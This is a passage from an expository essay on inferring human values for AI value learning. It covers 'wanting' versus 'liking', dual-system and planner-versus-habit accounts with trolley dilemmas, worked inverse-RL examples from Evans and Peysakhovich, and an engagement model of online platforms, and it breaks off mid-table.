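A donut buyer can also be drawn to something she doesn't expect to enjoy much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued since the late 1980s that the brain produces a reward's pull and its pleasure through partly separate mechanisms. He calls the pull "wanting", or incentive salience, and the pleasure "liking". He uses quotation marks to distinguish these terms from their everyday senses, since a person can want a pension in the everyday sense without feeling any pull when she sees the form.

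Researchers can measure "liking" in rats from their faces, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum would no longer seek out food or eat it. The rats still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Animals with raised dopamine worked harder for sweet food but didn't show more pleasure when they ate it.

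"Wanting" can also change in an instant. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) discusses an experiment that Berridge ran with Mike Robinson. A metal lever came through the wall of a rat's cage with a sound, and the rat then received a squirt of salt solution in the mouth. The solution was three times saltier than seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that predicted sugar.

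On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. Then they presented the salt lever again, this time with no salt. The rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as they had in training. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and a third lever, which predicted nothing, did not change.

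The rats changed their behaviour the first time they saw the lever again, before they had tasted salt in their new state, so a stored value can't explain the change. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted, and that their bodily state gave that taste a new value. The response was still Pavlovian, because nibbling the lever had never produced salt.

The experiment is better evidence that "wanting" can change without learning than that it can diverge from "liking", because some of the rats also licked their lips at the lever, so the pleasure they expected may have changed too. It is also a reason not to assume that a sudden or unfamiliar desire is an error, since an animal that really lacked salt would have been right to look for it.

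### Compulsive gambling under dopamine drugs

Dayan and Berridge also cite experiments in which stimulating dopamine or opioid systems multiplied the attraction of a cue an animal had already learned. Something similar seems to happen to some people with Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. In 2005, Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers while taking these drugs.

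In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a much larger survey of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. About 17% of those on dopamine agonists had problems with gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7% of those on other treatment. A survey can't prove that the drugs were responsible, since patients on different drugs may differ in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from individual cases in which gambling began after a patient started the drug or raised the dose, and stopped after doctors withdrew it.

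The cases don't show how much the patients enjoyed gambling, because a record of bets and losses doesn't measure pleasure. But they do show the problem for a preference model. A betting website that inferred preferences from clicks would conclude that a patient had come to value gambling highly in the months after her prescription. Yet she would have learned nothing new about gambling, and it would still be a bad use of her savings. Only the strength of her urge to gamble might give her a reason to bet more.

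### Choosing, enjoying and endorsing

Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin made a related distinction in a 1997 paper on the meaning of utility. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, which economists infer from behaviour. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts.

Kahneman and other colleagues had shown in 1993 that the two can differ. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, though it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. They seem to have relied on their memory of how each trial ended.

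"Liking" is close to experienced utility at a given moment. "Wanting" is only one part of decision utility. Nobody in the cold-water experiment craved the longer trial, and people routinely choose dental treatment without feeling drawn to it.

Endorsement is different again. Each of the following people has a different combination of the three:

| Case | "Wanting" | "Liking" | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
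| A patient on a dopamine drug feels drawn to slot machines she no longer enjoys | Yes | No | No |
| A dieter craves a donut and enjoys it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A father feels compelled to get up for his crying baby at 3 a.m. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A depressed man enjoys swimming once he is there, but feels no urge to go | No | Yes | Yes |
| A woman has a painful dental treatment | No | No | Yes |
| A man overhears a rival's humiliation, enjoys it and is ashamed | No | Yes | No |

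A model trained on choices would infer that the gambler values slot machines and would probably miss that the depressed man values swimming. Training it on pleasure instead would correct both mistakes, but the model would then infer that the father would rather ignore his baby and that the ashamed man would like to hear more. Many people knowingly endorse things that make their days less pleasant, such as caring for a sick parent, so experienced utility can't define reflective values, though it is often good evidence of them.

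### When an impulse is a reason to discount a choice

An impatient choice may still fit a person's reflective values, so impatience alone is not a reason to set the choice aside. Someone who takes $20 tonight over $68 in a month may have a bill to pay, or may doubt that the $68 will ever arrive. Glimcher and colleagues tried to remove that doubt by loading the money onto debit cards on the agreed dates, but few everyday promises are so reliable. She may also care more about this month than the next, and still say so after careful thought. In that case, a builder who corrected her discount rate would be replacing her values with his own.

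A reversal is better evidence because, unless the person learned something between her two choices, at least one of them must be wrong by her own standards. It doesn't show which one. Economists often side with the plan made in advance, but a plan to get up at five every morning may have been unrealistic from the start. If she paid for a commitment device, such as a savings account that blocks early withdrawals, that is some evidence that she endorses her plan.

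When someone gives health too little weight or considers it too late, discounting her choice is justified only by evidence that she wants health to count for more. A diet she chose for herself is evidence of this. She may have heard general medical advice and decided that she would rather eat cake, so the advice does not show what she wants.

Of the three, craving gives the strongest grounds for separating a person's choices from her values, because a smell or a drug can increase "wanting" without making the outcome any better for her. A builder can look for choices that follow the cue or the drug, that bring no extra enjoyment, and that the person disowns once the craving passes. McClure and colleagues mention a study in which people addicted to heroin discounted delayed money more steeply just before a dose of their opioid medication than just after it. If someone's patience rises and falls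 with her medication, her choices just before a dose are poor evidence of how much she cares about her future.

A model should not discount even a craving without evidence of this kind. Hunger, for example, is a craving, but a person who hasn't eaten since breakfast would not want a system to treat her wish for lunch as a lapse of self-control.

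## Does the goal-directed system hold a person's values?

Habits can become outdated, and Pavlovian responses can occur even when they do harm. A builder might instead look for a person's values in the goal-directed system, as Luke Muehlhauser suggested in his 2012 post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. He hoped this idea might help with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's extrapolated wishes.

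Stated a little more firmly than he put it, the argument is:

1. Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian systems all contribute to a person's choices.
2. On reflection, the person would reject the valuations of the habitual and Pavlovian systems.
3. The goal-directed system uses something like a utility function.
4. An observer should therefore infer that function and treat it as the person's values.

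Muehlhauser was tentative about most of this. He wrote that he "might embrace an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences" as his own values, having originally written "would". He found the idea "a little promising" but thought it "too early to tell" whether it would be useful, and in the comments he called it "extremely weak and preliminary". He also wanted to extrapolate that system's preferences rather than adopt them unchanged, so he expected reflection to overturn many of those too.

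Some lapses fit the argument well. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point at one of two trays, one with five treats and the other with two, and then receive the treats on the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand the rule, and end up with two. They surely still prefer more treats. Their mistake may come from a pull towards the fuller tray or from weak planning, but in either case the outcome they want is a better guide to their preferences than where they point.

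### Systems that alter one another

To use only the planner's valuations, a builder would have to separate them from those of the other two systems. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes models that add up the values the three systems give each action, then convert the totals into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. If the systems interacted only in this way, a builder who could estimate all three values could keep the planner's and drop the other two.

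But the systems may also change one another's values. Crockett discusses dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In one version, flipping a switch diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills a large man. In another, the switch opens a trapdoor that drops the man from a footbridge onto the track, where his body stops the trolley. One person dies and five live in both versions, yet people judge using the trapdoor to be worse.

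Crockett's explanation is that a Pavlovian reaction to the man's death cuts short the planner's search, so that whatever lies on the same branch of the decision tree counts for less. Suppose each life is worth 1 and the reaction cuts the weight of that branch to a fifth. On the side track, the man's death is a side effect and has its own branch, so flipping the switch is worth

$$5 - 0.2 \times 1 = 4.8$$

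With the trapdoor, the workers survive only because the man dies. Their rescue is on the same branch as his death, so flipping the switch is worth

$$0.2 \times (5 - 1) = 0.8$$

A complete search would give 4 in both cases. If Crockett is right, an observer who somehow isolated the planner's output would get 4.8 and 0.8, which already include the Pavlovian influence.

A defender of Muehlhauser's argument could reply that the observer should correct for this and infer what a complete search would have found. That is reasonable in principle, and Crockett cites substantial evidence that the three systems use at least partly distinct brain circuits. But the observer would then be estimating the result of a calculation the person never made. The observer would also be assuming that her reaction to using the man's body is a flaw in her search, when it might be part of what she values.

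### Love and friendship

Yudkowsky was suspicious of keeping only the part with a coherent utility function because it sounded so convenient. He could imagine a builder doing this and then learning that love and friendship had belonged to the two discarded systems. He objected that an early draft of Muehlhauser's post had misquoted him as welcoming the idea like "an enormous gift basket".

Later research gives Yudkowsky's worry some support. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, propose that up to three systems contribute to behaviour that benefits others. A person might help because she foresees the good it will do, because helping has been rewarding in the past, or because she responds reflexively to someone's distress. Because this is a framework for interpreting existing findings, it doesn't show how much of anyone's kindness depends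 on each system.

Friendship might also start with simple reinforcement. In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, values are influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated by particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding to see a friend smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a lasting influence on the person's choices. A builder who removed everything that reinforcement had produced might also remove the friendship.

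The best reply is that people can also care about their friends when they plan. Someone organising a surprise party has to predict what her friend will enjoy, and she may want the friend to be happy for the friend's own sake. If so, a model could leave out her habit of phoning the friend every Sunday and still represent the friendship.

One reader of the post raised a difficulty for this reply. Natural selection acted on the combined behaviour of the three systems, so the planner may undervalue an outcome because another system has always made up the difference. Suppose a person's friend is in hospital, and visiting her means giving up an evening worth 10. The planner values the visit at 5 and affection adds 15, so the person goes. A model that kept only the planner's 5 would infer that the person would rather stay at home.

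Another reader answered that the planner should be able to predict what the other systems will do. The person can foresee that she will feel guilty if she stays at home. But wanting to avoid guilt is different from caring about her friend, and a pill that removed the guilt would satisfy only the first. The objection is weaker if the three systems share one utility function, a possibility that Dayan allows. The planner would then already value the visit at 20, and the extra pull would only help the person to act. The argument depends on whether feelings of affection add to what an outcome is worth or only make a person more ready to pursue it.

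Another reader worried that a world built from planned preferences wouldn't be much fun, because some people may get much of their enjoyment from things they do without planning. Muehlhauser thought that people would, on reflection, want to redesign their minds to take pleasure in getting what they wanted. Perhaps some would, but others would prefer to keep the pleasures they have, and a preference model should not decide this for them.

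### Habits that preserve earlier thought

Suppose a woman gives up alcohol after months of thinking about what it is doing to her family. At first, she has to remind herself of her reasons whenever someone offers her a drink. A year later she says no out of habit, but that habit is one of the better guides to her values.

Crockett describes how planning could train a habit like this. In a class of algorithms called Dyna, a program learns from both real and simulated experience. It predicts an action's outcome from its model of the world, then updates the action's stored value as if that outcome had happened. In the earlier poisoned cheese example, the rat's stored value for pressing the lever fell below zero after seven bad meals. If simulated outcomes counted as much as real ones, seven simulated meals would have the same effect. The woman could likewise lower the stored value of accepting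 a drink by imagining the consequences.

A stored value can therefore preserve the result of careful thought, and can even be more reliable than planning at the moment of choice. At a wedding, the woman might reason that one glass will make the speeches more bearable and that she can stop there. She is considering outcomes, but she may not be looking as far ahead as the next morning. A model that gave more weight to her plan than to her habit would recommend the champagne.

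Muehlhauser's defenders can say that this loses nothing, because the woman endorses the habit when she thinks calmly, using her goal-directed system. They are probably right about her, but their defense now relies on what she would conclude in good conditions. A builder could use the same test to decide which of her plans to trust, so it no longer matters much whether habit or planning produced a given choice.

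### The man on the footbridge

A third version of the trolley dilemma is a harder case. There is no trapdoor, so stopping the trolley means pushing the man off the bridge by hand. Crockett notes that people are much less likely to endorse pushing him than releasing a trapdoor, although one person dies and five live either way.

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) argues that the division between stored and planned values explains moral judgement better than the usual contrast between emotion and reason. In the footbridge dilemma, planning favours pushing the man because of the consequences, but the stored value of pushing people, learned over a lifetime, counts against it.

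In Crockett's account, that experience might come from childhood. Children who hit or push others see their victims' distress and get punished, and adults tell them that hurting people is wrong. Pushing a person therefore acquires a negative stored value, while flipping a switch does not. A Pavlovian response may add to the difference, because the thought of screams and injuries tends to suppress action. New experience or simulated outcomes can change the stored value, but not the Pavlovian tendency to hold back.

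The evidence for this account is indirect. Crockett cites findings that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex are more willing to accept physical harm for a good result, and that stress and serotonin-enhancing drugs both make people less willing. Feelings clearly matter, but Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish feelings about what an action does to its victim from feelings about the action itself. Someone may be horrified by the man's death, by the thought of pushing him, or by both.

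If the account is right, a model that discarded the two simpler systems would infer that most people are willing to push a stranger to his death whenever that would save more lives. Yet many people who have thought hard about the case still believe pushing him is wrong, and some moral philosophers defend that view. The reaction may have come from a childhood lesson about hitting, but people can examine it as adults and decide to keep it.

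One could reply that learning where the reaction comes from should weaken it. A person who realises that she objects to pushing the man but not to opening the trapdoor may decide that physical contact is morally irrelevant. She would then have good reason to revise one of her two judgements, but she could revise either one. She might become willing to push the man, or decide that nobody should open the trapdoor.

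She may also distrust her own calculations. If the man will certainly die, pushing him saves lives on average only if the chance of stopping the trolley is greater than one in five. Someone on a real footbridge would have only seconds to estimate that chance. Crockett similarly notes that rules "help to keep us out of trouble" when outcomes are uncertain. Her reaction, like Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim, may be sound even if she can't fully justify it.

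A builder also could not avoid the problem by finding a separate moral system and protecting it. Greene and Young (2020) conclude that moral thinking depends on general systems for valuing actions and outcomes, none of which so far appears to be specifically moral. The same process may make someone recoil from pushing a man and from an unfamiliar food.

### The origin of a planner's goals

Even if people did reject everything that habit and impulse contribute, the goal-directed system might not supply values to replace it. A reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that "algorithms for maximizing utility are not utility functions". The same route-planning software can direct a driver to a hospital or a casino. Similarly, the fact that a person planned how to reach a goal is little evidence that she should want it.

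Another reader asked where the planner gets its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The algorithm for goal-directed choice takes the utility of each outcome as an input. Planning can show that a saucepan is useful for making soup, but something else has to make soup worth having. For food, that is largely hunger, and in the experiment with salt-deprived rats, a change in the body made a disgusting taste attractive. If all of a planner's final goals come from built-in rewards, the planner isn't an independent source of values, and none of its values would remain if a builder removed everything evolution put there.

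The origin of a goal doesn't determine whether a person endorses it. Parents can wholeheartedly endorse their love for their children while believing that evolution produced it. The same reasoning applies to a reflex of sympathy or an old habit of honesty. So Muehlhauser's description of the habitual and Pavlovian systems as "dumb systems that evolved for their computational simplicity" is not enough reason to reject what they contribute.

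Addiction shows that people can plan carefully for something they do not endorse. A man might save part of his wages for drugs, remember which doctors have refused him a prescription, and arrange each new supply before the last runs out. If he learned that his dealer was selling chalk, he would go elsewhere that day, so he would pass an outcome devaluation test. He also wants to be free of the drug, but an observer who inferred his values from his most skilful planning would conclude that it matters more to him than almost anything else.

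Cravings and plans can also work together. *Environmental control of social goals* discusses research in which a cue in a person's surroundings brings a rewarding outcome to mind, which then prompts actions that would achieve it. This behaviour is goal-directed even though a cue triggers it. For example, a man who runs into an old drinking companion might feel a craving and then plan his evening around it.

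Muehlhauser's proposal to extrapolate the planner's preferences offers an answer to this. With more knowledge and time to think, the addict would presumably give up the drug. But the builder then has to predict what the addict would conclude, and knowing that he planned his purchases doesn't help. In the comments, Muehlhauser accepted that extracting preferences from the brain first and extrapolating them afterwards might not work.

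### Values as learned estimates

In more recent accounts, several systems learn and share a person's values. These accounts use the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which arrives now, and value, which estimates the reward to come. Many reinforcement learning programs have a *critic*, which learns these estimates, and an *actor*, which selects actions. A planner can also use the critic's estimates for anything beyond the few steps it searches.

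A common rule for learning the value of a situation *s* is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *s*′ is the next situation, *r* is the reward on the way there, and α and γ are the learning rate and discount factor. The rule lets value spread backwards from a situation to those that lead to it. Sotala gives the example of a person who fears snakes, avoids zoos because they have snakes, and eventually becomes anxious about any situation where someone might invite her to a zoo. Suppose seeing a snake has a value of −1, everything else starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. After one visit in which she sees a snake, the value of being at the zoo falls to −0.45. Being invited has never hurt her, but the next time an invitation leads to a visit, the value of being invited falls to about −0.20.

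Sotala proposes that human values form when people develop concepts that group together situations in which they were rewarded, and then come to value those concepts for their own sake. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may form a concept of generosity and still value it when nobody is watching. If she stopped sharing as soon as the praise stopped, she would have valued generosity only as a means to praise. Sotala thinks the brain may store much of this value as the good or bad feeling attached to a concept.

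Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) gives culture a larger role. People learn concepts such as justice and loyalty mostly from the language around them, and attach positive or negative value to them through praise, blame and association with other valued ideas. They also develop habits of thought that put these values into practice. Millidge argues that no part of this system optimises a fixed utility function, which would explain why people's values conflict and why a conversation can change them. On this view, there may be no hidden utility function for an observer to infer.

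Both accounts are still hypotheses. Sotala acknowledges that his account does not yet make new testable predictions or fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Millidge's account depends on built-in rewards becoming sparse once people have enough food and shelter. This assumption may underestimate other drives, since well-fed people still care a lot about status and company.

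If something like this view is right, the donut buyer's urge to eat and her resolution to abstain may both get their force from learned estimates, one attached to the taste and the other to the idea of being healthy. The difference lies in her attitude to them, since she regards the resolution as her own and the urge as an intrusion. An observer should therefore try to infer that attitude, which they wouldn't find by asking which system was active. Removing all her stored values would also leave the planner without the estimates it needs wherever its search stops.

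A person's values can't be inferred from her built-in rewards alone. Someone who has never taken heroin might find it intensely rewarding if she tried it, but she doesn't value it now and may be determined never to start. It would be more useful to infer what she values, how strongly, and what she learned those values from. Sotala suggests that an AI could first identify a person's sources of reward, then work out which concepts have become valuable to her, and use both to predict how she would resolve a conflict between them.

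A map of a person's learned values would still include some that she might disown. Millidge describes how repeatedly mentioning two ideas together can transfer approval from one to the other, even when they have no logical connection, and considers this the basis of most propaganda. For example, a voter may come to support a tariff because politicians she admires keep mentioning it alongside freedom. Her support is a learned value like any other, and she may use it in careful planning. To find out whether she would endorse it, someone would have to ask her about the tariff separately from freedom.

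### Finding outdated values

The distinction between planning and habit is still useful when a person's circumstances have changed but her goals have not. A mother whose children have left home may keep cooking for four and throwing half the food away. Her goal is still to feed the people at her table, but there are now only two of them. A model that detected the change could suggest smaller portions without conflicting with anything she cares about, and she could quickly confirm the correction.

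Outdated habits of thought are harder to identify. Millidge notes that people often keep a way of judging things after giving up the values behind it. Someone who has lost her faith may still feel uneasy about working on Sundays. A model could reasonably flag the unease as possibly left over from her faith, but she might have come to value a weekly day of rest for other reasons. The mismatch is a good reason to ask her about it, but it doesn't justify scheduling her for Sunday shifts.

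When planning and habit agree, comparing them reveals even less. A lawyer may work seventy hours a week both out of habit and as part of a detailed plan to become a partner. If he wonders whether he should spend those evenings with his children instead, he is asking which goal should come first. Both goals could appear in his plans, and even a perfect test for habit would not determine how he should rank them.

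## Models that infer two sets of values from behaviour

Some researchers write equations for how a person's lasting values and passing impulses combine to produce behaviour, then look for the values and impulses that would best explain what she did. They don't try to classify her choices as habitual or planned, because nobody can do this reliably outside the laboratory, and knowing this wouldn't show whether she endorses those choices.

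A model can infer two sets of values from behaviour because impulses leave patterns that random error does not. For example, someone who takes a longer route to avoid a bakery is unlikely to have done so by accident. Researchers often label the impulsive set of values system 1 and the forward-looking set system 2, though these labels refer to terms in an equation, not regions of the brain.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

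People with present bias differ in whether they expect it. A *naive* planner assumes that she will rank her options later as she ranks them now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts that her ranking will change and plans for that. Evans and colleagues included both kinds of planner in a model of someone walking to a restaurant.

Her neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe and two identical branches of a donut shop. One branch is near her starting point, and the other is just off the shortest route to the cafe. Each restaurant gives one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides a payoff by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is now the number of steps until the payoff arrives.

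Suppose a donut brings 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, while the cafe brings 2 and then 4. The totals are 2 and 6, so the cafe is better overall. With *k* at 1, the second donut shop, five steps from the start, is worth

$$\frac{6}{1+5} - \frac{4}{1+6} = 0.43$$

When she is one step from its door, it is worth

$$\frac{6}{1+1} - \frac{4}{1+2} = 1.67$$

The same formula gives the values of her other options:

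| Destination | Steps from start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 0.53 | – |
| Second donut shop | 5 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| Cafe by the short route | 7 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| Cafe by a longer route | 9 | 0.56 | – |

A naive planner sets out for the cafe by the short route because that option has the highest value at the start, 0.69. Outside the second donut shop, a donut is now worth more to her than the cafe, so she goes in.

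A sophisticated planner foresees this. She expects the short route to end at the second donut shop, which is worth only 0.43 from the start, so she takes the longer route to the cafe. If the longer route did not exist, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, since she would end up eating a donut anyway.

### What a detour reveals

An observer who sees only the naive planner's path will find it hard to explain with a single fixed preference. She would have gone to the nearer shop if she wanted a donut, and kept walking if she wanted the cafe. A model without present bias has to attribute her path to a lot of random error.

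With present bias in the model, her path shows that she values the cafe enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the donuts. If everything else in the example stays the same, the cafe's later payoff must be between about 2.6 and 5.8. The sophisticated planner's detour narrows the range to between 3.7 and 5.8. Below 3.7 she would have settled for the nearer donut shop, and above 5.8 she could have taken the short route without giving in.

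In practice, the observer doesn't know the other numbers either. Evans and colleagues therefore consider many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and levels of random error, along with whether the person has present bias and foresees it. They start by treating all the combinations within fixed limits as equally likely, then update the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

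Here θ is one complete combination. The observer can then add up the probabilities of all combinations in which the cafe has the higher total undiscounted payoff. This is how the model could favour the cafe for a diner who had eaten donuts two times out of three.

Beliefs matter because they can explain a detour that looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. The neighbourhood also has a noodle shop, which is closed. Someone who took the longer route may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe when she found the shop closed. One walk isn't enough to tell which. If she took the same route again after learning that the noodle shop had closed, there would be much stronger evidence that she was avoiding temptation.

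The model can infer how impatient the person is and what she believes, but its builder has to supply the right map, the right form of discounting and sensible limits on every quantity. The builder could map a few streets, but would struggle to map a person's career or friendships.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked the model's inferences by asking people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the cafe, then rated possible explanations for a new one. When the new walk ended in the second donut shop, participants rated temptation highest, above alternatives such as wanting variety, preferring donuts and finding the cafe too far away. For the detour, they rated avoiding temptation highest.

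People who had not seen any earlier walks were less inclined to suspect temptation. In a second experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. One suggested that the diner had not known about the nearer donut shop. The model also gave these explanations more weight than temptation, because present bias produces either walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

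In the third experiment, 50 people judged the diner who chose donuts two times out of three. A small majority, 54%, thought she preferred the cafe, in line with the model. The reported margin was 7 percentage points either way, so the judges may have been evenly split. Still, a model that counted meals would have predicted that most of them would say donuts.

Agreement with human judges is limited evidence that the model is right. The diner is only a line on a drawing, so there is no fact about what she prefers, and people may make the same mistakes as the model. The restaurant study did not use real-world data or compare the model's inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences. Evans and colleagues planned to do both, according to a project description published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funded the work.

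The model's diner also plans every step, while real people often act from habit. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) point out that most theories of how we understand other people assume that they plan rationally. They ran a series of studies to test whether we also allow for habit. Everyday experience suggests that we do. For example, if a friend drives towards his old office on a Saturday, few passengers would conclude that he wants to go to work.

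If people are good at spotting habits, a builder could ask them to mark which of someone's actions look habitual, then give those actions less weight. The judges would need to know the person's history, though, because a stranger who saw the Saturday drive once would have no reason to suspect a habit.

### A price for overriding an impulse

Evans and colleagues give the diner one set of payoffs and let discounting distort it. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives a person two separate reward functions. She chooses the action that is best for system 2 after subtracting a cost for overriding system 1:

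$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,[\,r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\,]$$

*r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards that systems 1 and 2 assign to an action *a*, and *a*\* is the action with the highest *r*<sub>1</sub>. The bracketed term is how much lower *r*<sub>1</sub> is for *a* than for *a*\*. The control cost parameter ψ sets the penalty to system 2 for each unit of that difference.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. Her System 1 values are 1 for the donut and 0 for the smoothie, and her System 2 values are −1 for the donut and 1 for the smoothie. Eating the donut doesn't override System 1, so it is worth −1. Drinking the smoothie does, which subtracts ψ, so it is worth 1 − ψ. She chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2 and is indifferent if ψ is exactly 2.

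Now suppose that she orders today for tomorrow. Each system discounts the rewards by its own factor, say 0.99 for system 2 and 0.6 for system 1. The donut is worth −0.99 and the kale 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so she orders kale as long as

$$\psi \le 2 \times \frac{0.99}{0.6} = 3.3$$

A day's delay weakens the pull of the donut much more than it weakens her reasons for avoiding it. Three people who differ only in ψ would behave as follows:

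| ψ | Donut now | Kale now | Choice now | Donut tomorrow | Kale tomorrow | Choice for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Kale | −0.99 | 0.39 | Kale |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | Donut | −0.99 | −0.81 | Kale |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | Donut | −0.99 | −1.41 | Donut |

The person with ψ at 3 shows the familiar reversal, ordering kale for tomorrow but eating a donut today. The person with ψ at 4 orders donuts even a day ahead, although her system 2 ranks kale as far above donuts as the first person's does. If this model is right, a builder can't assume that choices made in advance are free of impulse.

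The person with ψ at 1 always drinks the smoothie, but resisting the donut cancels out the smoothie's value to her. Without the donut, the smoothie would be worth 1. Taking the donuts off the counter would help her even though she never buys one, but her purchase history wouldn't show this.

An observer cannot recover some of the model's quantities from choices. Doubling all of system 1's rewards and halving ψ would leave every choice the same. The observer could therefore estimate how much system 1 influences the person, but not whether that influence comes from strong cravings or weak self-control.

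### Recovering both sets of rewards

Peysakhovich tested whether an algorithm could recover the two sets of rewards from behaviour. He simulated people walking on a grid that held one donut and one kale smoothie. He set ψ to 5 and used discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99.

He used two versions of the control cost, which he also calls naive and sophisticated. Here the terms describe what system 1's valuation assumes about the future. The naive version calculates the cost of each step as if the person were going to fetch the donut straight afterwards, while the sophisticated version accounts for her continued resistance.

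In the naive version, the penalty for resisting is largest when the donut is close. When a person is right beside the donut, system 1 values it at 1. If she steps away, she will need two more steps to get back and eat it, which cuts its value to 0.6<sup>2</sup>, or 0.36. With ψ at 5, the penalty for stepping away is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. When the donut is four steps away, the penalty for the same step is only 0.69. These simulated people therefore kept well away from the donut on their way to the kale, while those in the sophisticated version passed closer to it.

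In both versions, people who started close enough to the donut ate it. In the naive version, for example, a step away from the donut would have carried a penalty of 3.2, while system 2 would have gained at most 2 from swapping it for kale.

Peysakhovich then applied three kinds of inverse reinforcement learning to many simulated walks from all over the grid. The first assumed a single rational reward function. Of the other two, one assumed naive control costs and the other assumed sophisticated ones.

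| Model used by the observer | Naive walks | Sophisticated walks |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Wrongly infers a liking for donuts | Wrongly infers a liking for donuts |
| Naive | Recovers both sets of rewards | Wrong, like the rational model |
| Sophisticated | Ranks the rewards correctly | Recovers both sets of rewards |

The rational model went wrong because of the walks that started near the donut. It had a single reward function, so it could explain why people ate donuts only by giving donuts a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this result would offer the dieter a donut when the alternative was nothing, although having nothing is better according to the dieter's system 2 values.

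The two correctly matched models inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. The naive model failed on sophisticated walks, which shows that a model with two systems can still fail if it is wrong about how they interact. This matters to builders because Peysakhovich regards it as an open question whether the naive or the sophisticated version describes people better.

This was also an easy test. All the data came from the same equations as the models, not from real people, and Peysakhovich supplied the true discount factors. Even so, ordinary fitting methods often got stuck on poor answers, so he had to use a slower search. The results show that the method can work if people behave as the equations assume, and that more data won't correct the errors of an observer who assumes a single reward function.

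Calling the rational model's answer wrong also assumes that system 2's rewards are the ones that count. Neither the equations nor the simulated walks establish this.

### When longer sessions are worse

Online platforms collect plenty of data on what their users do, such as clicks and viewing time, but little or none on how much their users benefit. They often use engagement, such as how long someone stays, as a proxy for benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform could harm its users by relying on time spent, even if its only goal is to make them happy.

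They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would be kind in the first case but unkind in the second.

In the model, a user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. Her session has two phases. In the first, she is interested, and after each item she stays interested with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. She gets an average value of *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of what she would otherwise be doing.

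In the second phase she has had enough and gains nothing more. But each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, and when it does, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. On average this adds *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup> + *p*<sup>3</sup> and so on, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each still costs her *W*. The expected length *T* of a session and its expected net value *S* are therefore

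$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

She visits the platform only if *S* is not negative.

Suppose *v* is 1.6, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She stays interested for five items on average, which are worth 5 × 0.6 = 3 to her in total. The platform now makes its content harder to put down, without making it any better:

| *p* | Items after she has had enough | Session length | Value of a visit |
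|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | She stays away | −1 if she visited |

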